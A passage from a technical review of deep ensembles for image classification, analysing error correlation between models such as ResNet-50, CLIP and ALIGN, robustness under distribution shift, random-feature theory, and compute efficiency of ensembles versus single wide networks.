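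Still, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues overstate the difference between models when their headings call the errors "uncorrelated". When two models are about equally accurate, kappa is almost identical to the ordinary correlation coefficient between their errors, and for ResNet-50 and ALIGN it is 0.37. If their errors were unrelated, exactly one of the two models would be right on 36.6% of images instead of 23.0%. Both are wrong on about 12.7% of images, more than twice the 5.8% expected by chance.

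The ALIGN ensemble's advantage has two sources. With $c$ for the conversion rate, the ensemble's lead over the average accuracy of its members is

$$\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ens}} - \frac{a_1+a_2}{2} = e\left(c-\frac12\right).$$

The lead is 0.085 × 0.13, or 1.1 points, for the reseeded pair and 0.23 × 0.33, or 7.6 points, for the ALIGN pair. If the ALIGN pair had converted only 63% of its disputed images, as the reseeded pair did, its lead would have been 3.0 points, so most of its lead comes from its higher conversion rate.

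### The order of the categories

Average error inconsistency rises from the reinitialization category to the dataset category, but individual models don't always follow this order. A ResNet-50 trained with heavy label smoothing has an error inconsistency of 11.3%, while MobileNet-V2, a different architecture, has only 10.3%. ViT-B/16, which was trained on ImageNet alone, disagrees with the base model more than SimCLR does, and more than ViT-S/16, which is in the dataset category because it was trained on the larger ImageNet-21k. The kappas show the same reversals, so differences in accuracy don't explain them.

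The framework category is particularly weak evidence. One of its two models, SimCLR, has a kappa of 0.65, about the same as the 0.64 of Inception-V3, an ordinary convolutional network trained on the same images with labels. The SimCLR model had also been fine-tuned (trained further) on ImageNet's labels before the comparison, which may have brought its errors closer to the base model's.

That last step is probably not the whole explanation. *On the surprising similarities between supervised and self-supervised models* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2020) compared 24 supervised networks with eight that had learned from ImageNet without labels. The eight were either ready-made SimCLR models or finished networks with only a single linear layer trained on top as a classifier. On silhouettes, edge drawings and pictures that combine one object's shape with another's texture, networks from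 different groups agreed in their errors as much as networks from the same group.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, extended the comparison to 52 models and 17 test sets. It again found that most models make similar errors, even when their training objectives differ. SimCLR was unusually robust to some distortions, but supervised networks trained with SimCLR's image distortions were just as robust. Only one of the 17 sets, the sketches, counts as natural shift in the sense used here, so this is indirect evidence about photographs. But like the results in the table, these findings suggest that changing the objective while keeping the same training images does little to decorrelate errors.

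### The prediction head

Zero-shot ALIGN also differs from the base model in its prediction head, which turns the network's internal features into scores for the 1,000 classes. A zero-shot model's head is built from the class names, while CLIP-S in the table above has a linear classifier trained on ImageNet's labels. The appendix of Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues lists several models in both forms, including some outside the main accuracy band. The table below adds the kappas.

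| Model | Head | Own accuracy | Error inconsistency | Kappa | Ensemble with ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-S | Zero-shot | 63.3% | 26.8% | 0.38 | 78.0% |
| CLIP-S | Trained on ImageNet | 75.7% | 16.9% | 0.54 | 80.4% |
| CLIP-L | Zero-shot | 76.6% | 21.4% | 0.41 | 83.2% |
| CLIP-L | Trained on ImageNet | 85.0% | 16.4% | 0.48 | 85.4% |
| ALIGN | Zero-shot | 75.5% | 23.0% | 0.37 | 83.4% |
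| ALIGN | Trained on ImageNet | 84.7% | 16.8% | 0.47 | 85.5% |
| BiT | JFT's classes mapped to ImageNet's | 65.6% | 27.4% | 0.34 | 77.9% |
| BiT | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | 82.9% | 15.9% | 0.51 | 84.3% |

In all four cases, training on ImageNet's labels makes the model's errors more like ResNet-50's. This happens for CLIP-L and ALIGN even though their trained versions are much more accurate than ResNet-50, and that accuracy gap alone limits kappa to about 0.73. The effect is harder to measure for CLIP-S and BiT because their versions without ImageNet training are much less accurate than ResNet-50, and this gap also lowers their kappas.

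BiT learned from labels rather than text, yet without any ImageNet training it has the lowest kappa of all. A large difference in errors therefore evidently doesn't require an image-text objective, although it may require a model that hasn't trained on ImageNet's labels.

Some of this disagreement may be about labelling conventions rather than what the models can recognise. ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", and a model that works from the names has little chance of matching the annotators' choices between them. ResNet-50 has learned these conventions from 1.2 million examples. Part of the seven-point gain would then come from combining ResNet-50 with a model that lacks them.

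Training a head is a simpler way to supply them. ALIGN with a trained head reaches 84.7% alone, more than the 83.4% of zero-shot ALIGN and ResNet-50 together, and it needs only one network per image. CLIP-L with a trained head also beats the ensemble that contains its zero-shot version. The weaker CLIP-S reaches only 75.7% with a trained head, less than the 78.0% of its zero-shot ensemble. So on ordinary images, the most striking ensemble in the study is less accurate than a single model built from one of its members. This might not hold on shifted images, since training on ImageNet's labels might make the model less robust.

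### Specialization

The conversion rates increase from the top to the bottom of the first table because differently trained models are confident on different images. To show this, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues compare two models by plotting each image as a point whose coordinates are the models' confidences. Both models are equally confident on an image that falls on the diagonal, and the angle away from the diagonal shows which model is more confident. The researchers then look at the disputed images.

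When only one of two ResNet-50s with different seeds classifies an image correctly, it is not noticeably more confident than the other. With EfficientNet-B3 and ResNet-50, the model that alone is right does tend to be more confident. This pattern is strongest with CLIP-S and ResNet-50, where whichever model is right tends to be much more confident than the other.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues call this specialization, and for CLIP-S it follows the subject of the photograph. CLIP-S does better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet classes 500 to 900, which are mostly man-made objects, and worse on classes 0 to 300, which are from nature. EfficientNet-B3 shows no such division. They suggest that CLIP-S probably differs because its training images were collected separately and in a very different way. The same division appears between CLIP-S and SimCLR, which first learned from ImageNet without labels,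 and this fits the explanation that the training data causes the division.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues tried to exploit this division by giving ResNet-50 more weight on nature classes and CLIP-S more weight on man-made ones. Accuracy rose from 80.424% to 80.452%, a gain of 14 images out of 50,000. Presumably the models' confidences already contain most of this information once the temperatures are right. If so, an ensemble doesn't need a separate rule for weighting its members by subject, at least on images that resemble those used to set the temperatures.

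### Combining features instead of predictions

Two models could make different errors because they extract different information from an image, or because they use the same information differently. To find out which, Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues combined the models' features, the numbers each network computes just before its head.

They took a random share of ResNet-50's features and the complementary share of another model's, for example 25% and 75%, and trained a linear classifier on the combined list using ImageNet. The combined list was never longer than ResNet-50's own, so a gain couldn't come from having more features. A mixture beat the complete features of either model, so each model had captured something useful that the other had missed. The advantage grew as the training methods diverged, and CLIP-S was the best partner.

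In a second test, they ranked the joined features by covariance, a measure of how much they vary together, and kept the ones they judged most diverse. The average number of features needed to reach 76% accuracy was 2,304 when the partner was a reseeded ResNet-50, 2,057 when it had different hyperparameters, 1,392 when it had a different architecture and 512 when it had different training data. This result is harder to interpret because CLIP's features may already be more compact. A fair control would apply the same selection to CLIP-S alone.

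The benefit carried over to Pascal VOC, a set of photographs that can each contain several of 20 kinds of object. This test used linear classifiers trained on the features of very accurate models and of CLIP-S. The best pair scored 91.4% in mean average precision, which measures how well the right images are ranked first for each class, against 90.7% for the best single model. The most accurate ImageNet model in the group was not part of the best pairs. But the classifiers were trained on Pascal VOC's own labels, which someone facing an unexpected shift would not have.

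Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that centered kernel alignment, a common measure of how similar two networks' features are, predicted shared errors poorly. Comparing features directly with this measure is therefore not a reliable way to choose which models to combine.

### Weak partners and strong ones

A weaker model can improve an ensemble if it specializes in different images from the other members, although the usual advice is to combine models that are individually good. Zero-shot CLIP-S classifies only 63.3% of ImageNet images correctly, 13 points fewer than ResNet-50, yet adding it raises ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.2% to between 77.7% and 78.0% (the paper's text and appendix differ). Adding a second ResNet-50 of equal accuracy raises it only to 77.3%. Because the gap between CLIP-S and ResNet-50 is so wide, their ensemble must correctly classify more than 74% of the images that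 only one of them gets right to beat ResNet-50 alone. It correctly classifies about 80%.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues then improved stronger models with weaker ones. Starting from the fine-tuned BiT at 82.9% accuracy, they repeatedly added whichever lower-accuracy model helped most. None of the added models exceeded 77.4% alone, but the final ensemble reached 86.7%. The researchers don't mention using a separate set of images to choose the members, so the 86.7% may be somewhat optimistic.

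The best first partner was always a model with a different kind of training:

| Stronger model | Best weaker partner | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-L, trained head (85.1%) | SEResNeXt-26d, supervised on ImageNet (77.6%) | 85.7% |
| ALIGN, trained head (84.7%) | Inception-V3, supervised on ImageNet (77.9%) | 85.8% |
| EfficientNet-B3, supervised on ImageNet (80.9%) | ALIGN, zero-shot (75.5%) | 84.9% |
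| BiT, fine-tuned (82.9%) | ALIGN, zero-shot (75.5%) | 83.2% |

The EfficientNet-B3 result is the most impressive, a gain of four points from a partner more than five points weaker. The BiT row is hard to reconcile with the appendix, where plain ResNet-50 raises the same BiT model to 84.3%. Either ResNet-50 was not among the candidates or one of the numbers is wrong.

If one model is too weak, averaging it with a stronger model gives lower accuracy than the stronger model alone. MPL, the most accurate model in the study, was trained on JFT images labelled by a second, "teacher" network. Averaging it with ResNet-50 lowers accuracy from 90.2% to 89.0%. Two large vision transformers also lose accuracy when paired with ResNet-50, one going from 88.9% to 88.4% and the other from 88.3% to 87.5%.

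Combining MPL with ResNet-50 loses accuracy relative to MPL alone because ResNet-50 is right and MPL wrong on only about 1.7% of all images (the dominance probability of the previous section). The two models dispute 17.4% of the images, a larger share than CLIP-S and ResNet-50 do. To match MPL, the ensemble would have to convert 90% of these disputed images into correct predictions. It converts 83%, the same rate that gives the ALIGN pair its gain of seven points. A smaller weight for ResNet-50 would reduce the loss, but even a perfect selector could add only about 1.7 points to MPL's accuracy.

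This matters more as single models improve. The study's largest gains come from combining two models with about 76% accuracy, but someone who can use a 90% model would not start with those. The study doesn't show whether a 90% model would gain from a similarly accurate partner trained very differently, because its appendix pairs MPL only with ResNet-50.

### Do the differences survive a natural shift?

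All of these ensembles were scored on ImageNet's validation images. On shifted images, the members' accuracies change by different amounts. Their confidences may also change by different amounts, and the high conversion rates depend on those confidences.

Specialization seems to persist in some form. *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP* (2023) compared supervised models with CLIP on seven variants of ImageNet. CLIP was better on renditions and sketches (ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch), while the supervised models were better on most of the others. An ensemble could use this difference, but the stronger member changes from one shift to the next. An average with fixed weights would adapt only if the members' confidence rose and fell with their accuracy.

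No published study appears to have repeated the 82-model comparison on naturally shifted versions of ImageNet. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues point to a medical example, although later studies of pretrained model pairs come closer to such a comparison. In the medical example, *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) trained networks to recognise 26 common skin conditions in photographs and to flag rarer conditions absent from training.

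The study used 40 models, built from four kinds of pretraining, two loss functions and five seeds. Grouping the models by how often their answers differed mainly separated those pretrained only on everyday photographs from those that had also learned from unlabelled skin images. The loss function made the second-largest difference and the seed made the smallest, although a new seed changed only the last layers and the order of the training images. This is an independent check on the idea that pretraining separates models more than seeds do.

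A greedy search then chose five of the 40 models, three with one kind of pretraining and two with another. The table compares this mixture with the best ensembles of five models that differ only in seed. AUROC is the chance that a case of an unseen condition gets a higher outlier score than a case of a known one.

| | Best same-type ensemble | Mixed ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting unseen conditions (AUROC) | 81.6% | 83.0% |
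| Accuracy on the 26 known conditions | 75.8% | 76.3% |

The difference in accuracy is about six of 1,192 test cases, a gap that chance could easily produce. The gain in detection is more substantial, but the search chose from 40 models, while each same-type ensemble used all five of its seeds. The detection results of Roy and colleagues, like the early tests of deep ensembles on unfamiliar classes, also provide little evidence about accuracy under natural shift.

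An earlier experiment, by Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues (2020) in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning*, is more relevant. They started with a generalist, a BiT ResNet-50 pretrained on all of JFT, and made 244 experts by training copies of it further, each on one branch of JFT's classes. They selected experts that seemed suited to ImageNet, fine-tuned them and combined them greedily. They compared this ensemble with one made of copies of the generalist fine-tuned with different hyperparameters. Because the generalist had already been trained on all of JFT, the experts' further training changed which classes were emphasized but added no new images.

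The expert ensemble was slightly more accurate on ordinary ImageNet images. On the shifted sets, it was 2.2 points more accurate on average and led on all but one. That average includes ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and video frames, but also the synthetic corruptions of ImageNet-C. This is the best sign in these experiments that variety from pretraining helps on naturally shifted photographs, though it comes from one architecture and one labelled dataset. Larger differences in training might help more.

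However, the experts may not have helped because of their different emphases. Mustafa and colleagues also tested their ensembles on 19 small classification tasks with 1,000 training examples each:

| Model or ensemble, pretrained on JFT | Average accuracy on the 19 tasks |
|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 70.6% |
| One ResNet-152x4, a much larger network | 76.2% |
| One generalist fine-tuned with different seeds | 74.9% |
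| One generalist fine-tuned with different hyperparameters | 75.6% |
| Experts | 76.4% |
| Generalists pretrained from different seeds | 76.5% |
| Experts and generalists | 76.8% |

Generalists pretrained separately on identical data did as well as the experts. On these tasks, it mattered that the members differed before fine-tuning, but changing the pretraining seed worked as well as changing the emphasis of the data. The ensembles also matched the much larger single network, using less than a sixth of its computation in the most favourable case. Mustafa and colleagues didn't test the separately pretrained generalists on the shifted ImageNet sets, so it is unknown whether the experts' lead on those sets would hold against them.

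They also did not compare the expert ensemble with a single model that was equally accurate on ordinary images. Its 2.2-point lead is over another ensemble that was slightly less accurate on ordinary images too. Part of that lead would be expected, since models that are more accurate on ordinary images are generally more accurate on shifted ones.

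## Ensembles against single models of equal accuracy: is there any extra robustness?

Abe and colleagues compared several hundred ensembles with single models that were equally accurate on ordinary images, a comparison missing from Mustafa and colleagues' study. The ensembles, including the heterogeneous ones, did about as well as the single models on shifted images. However, each ensemble's members had all learned from the same dataset, so the result may not extend to ensembles whose members have different training data.

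### How they built the ensembles

Abe and colleagues used 137 CIFAR-10 networks from Miller and colleagues, covering 32 architectures with two to five seeds each. For ImageNet, they used the 78 "standard" networks of Taori and colleagues, each with a different architecture. They also used five seeds each of ten CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet architectures.

Each homogeneous ensemble combined four of the five seeds of one architecture. Each heterogeneous ensemble combined four networks drawn at random from a bin of networks with similar ordinary accuracy. This avoids the problem with pairing MPL and ResNet-50, which failed because one member was much weaker than the other.

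Five seeds per architecture allow only five groups of four, so there are at most 15 homogeneous ensembles across the three ImageNet architectures. The ImageNet comparison has 274 ensembles, so nearly all of them must be heterogeneous.

### The ensembles lie on the trend

For each kind of model, Abe and colleagues fitted a line that relates error on shifted images to error on ordinary images:

| Shifted test set | Models | Number | Slope (standard error) | R² |
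|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Single | 93 | 0.105 (0.002) | 0.994 |
| ImageNetV2 | Ensembles | 274 | 0.101 (0.001) | 0.995 |
| ImageNetV2 | All | 367 | 0.102 (0.001) | 0.995 |
| CINIC-10 | Single | 54 | 0.029 (0.006) | 0.883 |
| CINIC-10 | Ensembles | 380 | 0.039 (0.002) | 0.848 |
| CINIC-10 | All | 434 | 0.038 (0.002) | 0.853 |

The paper doesn't explain the scale of these slopes. They can't be plain slopes of one error rate against the other, because those would be close to 1 on ImageNetV2 (Recht and colleagues' line has a slope of 1.11). Only the comparison between single models and ensembles is informative.

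On ImageNetV2, any gap between the two lines must be small, because one line through all 367 models fits as well as two separate lines. The paper gives no intercepts, and equal slopes alone would not rule out a gap.

The evidence from CINIC-10 is weaker. The ensembles' slope is about a third steeper than the single models', though the latter is so uncertain that chance could explain the difference. Abe and colleagues write that the slopes differ by at most 1%, but that is the absolute difference, 0.010. The fit is also much looser than the 99.1% that Miller and colleagues obtained on the same test set after transforming both accuracies, which Abe and colleagues did not do. For CIFAR-10.1, Abe and colleagues' paper repeats the CINIC-10 numbers, so only a scatter plot is available, in which ensembles and single models overlap.

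Log loss and Brier score gave the same result. These metrics matter because averaging is guaranteed to improve both over the members' average, and much of the early case for deep ensembles was based on them. Calibration was harder to judge, since expected calibration error on ordinary images hardly predicts it on shifted ones. The one exception was CIFAR-10.1, where ensembles had somewhat lower expected calibration error than would be expected from the single models.

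### Why more disagreement need not help

Fort and colleagues found that separately trained networks disagree more on corrupted images, but the extra gain from ensembling them there can be small. An ensemble's lead over its members' average accuracy is $e(c-\frac12)$, where $e$ is the error inconsistency and $c$ is the conversion rate.

For the two ResNet-50s with different seeds from the previous section, exactly one model is right on 8.5% of ordinary images. Their ensemble gets 63% of those images right, which gives it a lead of 1.1 points over a single model. Recht and colleagues' line predicts 64.4% accuracy on ImageNetV2 for networks of this accuracy. If kappa stays at 0.77, exactly one model will be right on about 10.5% of the images there. To be exactly on the line, the ensemble would need a lead of 1.2 points, which it would reach by getting 62% of those images right. If it still got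 63% right, its lead would be 1.4 points.

So even if the ensemble kept resolving disagreements between its members equally well, the bonus would be less than 0.2 points, too small to detect in one ensemble with 10,000 test images. For a pair as different as ResNet-50 and zero-shot ALIGN, the same calculation gives a bonus of about 1.2 points if both models lie on the line. A pool of similar networks should therefore show very little bonus on a mild shift, whether or not diversity helps in general.

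### An ensemble and a wide network improve on the same images

Equal accuracy doesn't imply equal behaviour, so Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble with a larger network image by image. The ensemble consisted of four ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. The larger network was WideResNet-18-4, a version with four times the width. The two were very closely matched:

| | Four ResNet-18s | One WideResNet-18-4 |
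|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 94.26% | 94.28% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10.1 | 86.10% | 86.26% |
| Brier score, CIFAR-10 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, CIFAR-10.1 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

For each image, they calculated how much the ensemble and the wider model each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18. The two models' gains had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1, so ensembling and widening evidently help on many of the same images.

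These correlations are inflated because both gains are measured against the same ResNet-18. If $B$ is the ResNet-18's score on an image, and $E$ and $S$ are the scores of the ensemble and the wide network, the gains are $B-E$ and $B-S$. Even if the three scores had equal variance and were uncorrelated, the gains would have a correlation of 0.5, because $B$ appears in both.

Abe and colleagues dealt with this by also comparing two single networks with each other, and two ensembles with each other. They found no statistically significant difference between these pairings and the original one. An ensemble and a wide network therefore seem to resemble each other about as much as two ensembles do, although this result doesn't rule out a difference.

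The ensemble and the wide network are equally accurate, but the wide network needs about sixteen times the computation of one ResNet-18, while the ensemble needs only four times.

### Disagreement as a sign of uncertainty

Deep ensembles have a second reputation, for recognising when an image is unfamiliar. The idea is that members trained on the same photographs will agree on similar ones and diverge elsewhere. To test it, Abe and colleagues split an ensemble's uncertainty into two parts. If $U(f)=1-\sum_k f_k^2$ measures how spread out a prediction is over the classes, then

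$$U(\bar f) = \mathrm{Var}(f_1,\dots,f_M) + \frac{1}{M}\sum_i U(f_i).$$

The first part is the members' disagreement and the second is their average individual uncertainty. Disagreement rose on shifted images. But among images with the same average individual uncertainty, disagreement was almost the same on ordinary and shifted images, differing by about 1% in the two main examples. The members disagree more under shift because each is less sure, so their disagreement adds little information beyond a single network's own uncertainty.

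### How far the result reaches

Abe and colleagues confirm that ensembles beat their members on shifted images, and they recommend ensembling as a dependable way to improve a network. But they reject the idea that diversity brings robustness beyond what the higher ordinary accuracy predicts. On this evidence, averaging is still worthwhile for someone who already has four similar networks, but there is no reason to expect an ensemble to do better on new photographs than an equally accurate single network.

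This result may not extend to ensembles that combine models trained on different data. Abe and colleagues included no such models, and in the 82-model comparison by Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues, these models produced the largest differences in error.

They also drew members at random instead of choosing networks that complement each other. The same group studied that choice later. Two networks in the same accuracy bin may have different architectures and still fail on mostly the same images. Zaidi and colleagues found that mixing architectures barely increased disagreement on CIFAR-10.

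The natural shifts (ImageNetV2, CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10) were also mild. Abe and colleagues did not test their ensembles on renditions, sketches or ObjectNet's unusual scenes. Their result is strong evidence about how ensembles trained only on ImageNet perform on ImageNetV2, but not about every ensemble and every shift.

### A theory of ensembles as wide models

In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2025) offer a mathematical explanation for why ensembling resembles widening. They study a simplified network called a random-feature regressor, which predicts a number:

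$$h(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\phi(\omega_i, x)\,\theta_i.$$

Here $\phi(\omega_i,x)$ is a feature of the input $x$. Its parameters $\omega_i$ are random and stay fixed, so training adjusts only the weights $\theta_i$. This is like training only the last layer of a network with $D$ hidden units.

The theory concerns overparameterized models, which have more features than training examples ($N$) and so can fit every example exactly. Many settings of the weights do this, and training that starts with all weights at zero reaches the setting with the smallest weights. The members of an ensemble differ only in their random features.

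As $D$ grows, the randomness averages out and the regressor approaches a fixed function,

$$h_\infty(x) = k_N(x)^\top K^{-1}y.$$

The vector $y$ contains the training targets. The kernel $k(x,x')$ is the average of $\phi(\omega,x)\phi(\omega,x')$ over all random features, and it measures how similar the feature values of two inputs are. $K$ contains the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs, and $k_N(x)$ contains the kernel values between $x$ and each training input. The central theorem of Dern and colleagues is that an infinite ensemble of finite-width regressors equals this single infinitely wide regressor at every input.

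The proof splits the features of a new input into a part that can be predicted linearly from the features of the training inputs and a remainder that is uncorrelated with them. The first part contributes exactly $h_\infty(x)$, whatever features a member has. The remainder adds an error that varies from member to member. If these errors average to zero, only $h_\infty(x)$ remains.

Earlier proofs assumed Gaussian features, which make the remainder independent of the training features and its average contribution zero. Dern and colleagues want to cover more realistic features, for which the two parts are uncorrelated but may depend on each other. They assume only that the product of the two parts has no heavy tails and that the feature matrix has full rank.

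As stated, the theorem appears to be too general. Suppose that there is one training input, with feature value $\omega$, and one new input, with feature value $\omega^3$, where $\omega$ is 1 or 2 with equal probability. A member with two features predicts the training target multiplied by

$$\frac{\omega_1^4+\omega_2^4}{\omega_1^2+\omega_2^2}.$$

This factor is 1 if both features are 1, 4 if both are 2, and 3.4 otherwise, so an infinite ensemble multiplies the target by 2.95. The infinitely wide regressor multiplies it by 3.4. The example satisfies both assumptions, but the predictions differ because averaging ratios generally gives a different result from dividing the averages.

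The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/D$, and with 100 features it is only about 0.006. The equality is exact for Gaussian features and a good approximation for wide members in examples like this one. Consistent with this, Dern and colleagues found no visible difference in their experiments between an average of 10,000 random-feature models and the infinitely wide one.

They also consider finite budgets, comparing an ensemble of $M$ members with $D$ features each to a single model with all $MD$ features. Averaging $M$ independent members divides the variance of the prediction by $M$. Making a single model $M$ times wider has roughly the same effect, because its variance is roughly inversely proportional to its number of features, so the two should have similar errors. This reasoning applies to each input separately, so it holds for both ordinary and shifted inputs. In an experiment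 with small neural networks that predicted house prices, ensembles and single networks with equal numbers of parameters had similar errors.

The argument needs every member to have the same training set and the same distribution of features, because only then do they all approach the same $h_\infty$. Suppose that half the members have features with kernel $k_1$ and half have features with kernel $k_2$. A large ensemble approaches

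$$\tfrac12\,k_{1,N}(x)^\top K_1^{-1}y + \tfrac12\,k_{2,N}(x)^\top K_2^{-1}y,$$

which is generally not what either kind of regressor approaches when one widens it. A single wide model with both kinds of feature would have the averaged kernel $(k_1+k_2)/2$ and would usually make different predictions again. If the members also have different training data, then even the targets in $y$ differ. The theory thus explains why an ensemble of reseeded networks behaves like a wider network, but it makes no prediction about combining ResNet-50 with an image-text model.

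Hao, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *On the Benefits of Over-parameterization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, analyse a random-feature model trained on inputs $x$ and tested on inputs $x+\delta$, where the shift $\delta$ is independent of $x$ and the true relation between input and output stays the same. Under their assumptions, more training data removes the model's excess error on ordinary inputs but leaves some on shifted inputs. Widening the model reduces this remaining error, and averaging several independently trained models has a similar effect. This agrees with Abe and colleagues' finding that ensembling and larger models both help under shift.

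### Why similar models fall on one line

The other theoretical account, *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?* (Mania and Sra, 2020), derives the trend itself from how similar image classifiers are. It uses the dominance probability, the share of images that only the less accurate of two models gets right. Among 66 ImageNet models, this probability was below 9% for every pair and below 5% for 76% of the pairs.

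Suppose first that a more accurate model gets right every image that a less accurate one does. Three such models might have accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80%. The second then gets a further 10% of images right, and the third adds another 10%. Whether the three models lie on a line under shift depends only on how the shift changes the shares of these two groups of images. The models stay exactly on a line if both groups grow or shrink by the same factor, and close to a line if the factors differ a little.

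Mania and Sra therefore need to limit how much such groups can change. For any three models, they look at the groups of images that some but not all of them get right. A group with share $p$ of the ordinary images must have a share $q$ of the shifted images that satisfies

$$(1-\delta_1)\,p-\nu_1 \;\le\; q \;\le\; (1+\delta_2)\,p+\nu_2.$$

They checked all 274,560 such groups for the 66 models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2. The condition holds if a group may shrink by up to 31% plus 0.5 points, or grow by up to 38% plus 0.8 points.

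With these values, the middle of the three nested models can be at most 5.5 points from the line through the other two. If the dominance probability can be as high as 5%, the limit rises to 8.4 points. If the models made unrelated errors, the middle one could be 16.3 points off the line under a shift of the same size, so the explanation depends on the models being similar.

The models follow the trend much more closely than the theory guarantees. With both accuracies transformed, every model in the set was within about one point of the trend on ImageNetV2. For CIFAR-10.1, the condition holds only with $\delta_2=1.7$, which gives almost no guarantee, though most groups stay within tighter limits. The theory predicts a rough line but doesn't fully explain why the line is so sharp.

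Mania and Sra don't discuss ensembles, but their reasoning suggests where an ensemble of similar networks should fall. A member can be right where the ensemble is wrong only on images that the members dispute. Two ResNet-50s with different seeds dispute 8.5% of images, and their ensemble gets 37% of those wrong, which is 3.1% of all images. These are split between the two members, so each member's dominance probability relative to the ensemble (the chance that the member is right and the ensemble wrong) is only about 1.6%. The ensemble is almost a nested improvement on its members, so it should lie near their line.

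The account also gives two ways a new model could depart from the line. It may differ enough from earlier models that the dominance probability is no longer small. Or it may be right on images that become much more common under shift, which Mania and Sra think could happen if it had different training data. Zero-shot image-text models, some of which lie above the trend by themselves, could meet both conditions. An ensemble of networks trained only on ImageNet is unlikely to meet either.

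### Equal computation

If an ensemble and a larger network are equally accurate and equally robust, the one that needs less computation is preferable. *When Ensembling Smaller Models is More Efficient than Single Large Models* (Kondratyuk, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compares models by their accuracy and the number of arithmetic operations they need to classify an image. On CIFAR-10, eight narrow Wide ResNets matched the 95% accuracy of one network four times as wide, with about half the operations.

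The ImageNet experiments used EfficientNets, a family of networks that increase in depth, width and image resolution together from B0 to B7. Ensembles of B0, the smallest, gave less accuracy for their computation than a single B1. But two B3s were more accurate than one B4 and needed fewer operations.

Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Committees*, extended the comparison to the largest EfficientNets and included the cost of training:

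| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Operations per image (billions) | Training (TPU-days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One B6 | 83.7% | 19.1 | 128 |
| One B3 and two B4s | 83.6% | 10.6 | 88 |
| One B7 | 84.1% | 37.0 | 160 |
| Two B5s | 84.1% | 20.5 | 96 |
| Three B5s | 84.3% | 30.8 | 144 |

Small single networks were again more efficient than ensembles of even smaller ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that small networks fail mainly because they are too simple for the task, a problem averaging can't fix. The errors of large networks depend more on random variation in training, which averaging reduces.

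These results can be reconciled with the theory of Dern and colleagues, in which an ensemble and a single model of equal size perform alike. The theory uses random-feature models, where quadrupling the width quadruples the number of weights. Quadrupling the width of a convolutional network multiplies its computation by about sixteen, so an ensemble can resemble a wider network while needing much less computation.

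Neither group tested its ensembles on shifted images. But if Abe and colleagues are right that ensembles and single models follow the same trend, the saving in computation should carry over to mild shifts. Recht and colleagues' line predicts about 73% on ImageNetV2 for both the pair of B5s and the B7, and the pair needs little more than half the B7's operations.

Wang and colleagues reduced computation further with cascades, which run the members one after another and stop once the averaged prediction is confident enough. A cascade of one B3 and up to three B5s reached 84.2% with an average of 6.9 billion operations, because 67% of images needed only the B3. This reduction may not survive a shift, since more images will go through every member if confidence falls. The cascade will also stop before the other members can correct a network that is confidently wrong.

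Kondratyuk and colleagues found that ensembles of different architectures were no better than single networks of the same speed, and that ensembling copies of the best single design gave the largest improvement. They had searched automatically for two or three designs that would work well together, with a limit on how slow the slowest could be, and then trained them fully. They caution that this was one simple search on one dataset. Zaidi and colleagues, who trained a much larger pool and selected from it greedily, did obtain small gains from mixing architectures.

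More recent comparisons at equal compute come from language models, usually trained on a limited amount of text. This resembles ImageNet training, where networks see the same 1.2 million images many times. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) found that, for sufficiently large models, training two with 300 million parameters each is better than training one with 600 million. According to *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026), the budget above which an ensemble is worthwhile grows with the size of the dataset to the power 1.9, so doubling the data multiplies that budget by about 3.7. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) predicts that ensembles overtake single models at equal training compute beyond a certain scale, provided that its fitted laws still hold there.

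The outcome can depend on which single models the researchers include. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (2026), widening one model was better at low budgets and ensembling was better at higher ones. But when the comparison included single models up to sixteen times wider than before, the widest beat the ensembles of narrower members at large budgets. The same doubt applies to the EfficientNet results, since B7 is only one way to build a larger network. Two B5s use less compute than a B7, but a better-designed large network might use even less.

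## Choosing or training members for diversity: what it costs

In their 2022 comparison, Abe and colleagues built ensembles from randomly drawn networks of similar accuracy. A year later, in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, they tested choosing members that disagree and training members to disagree. With networks of the size people normally use, encouraging disagreement usually made the ensemble worse, and strong members helped more than varied ones. Other researchers have had more success by requiring disagreement only on unlabelled images from outside the training set, although much of the benefit comes from picking one good member rather than from averaging.

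### Changing the penalty on disagreement

When networks train independently, each minimises its own loss. The average of these losses equals the ensemble's loss plus the Jensen gap, so ordinary training already penalises disagreement. One of the four training losses that Abe and colleagues tested varies the size of this penalty:

$$\mathcal L = \ell(\bar f, y) + (1+\gamma)\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\ell(f_i,y) - \ell(\bar f,y)\right].$$

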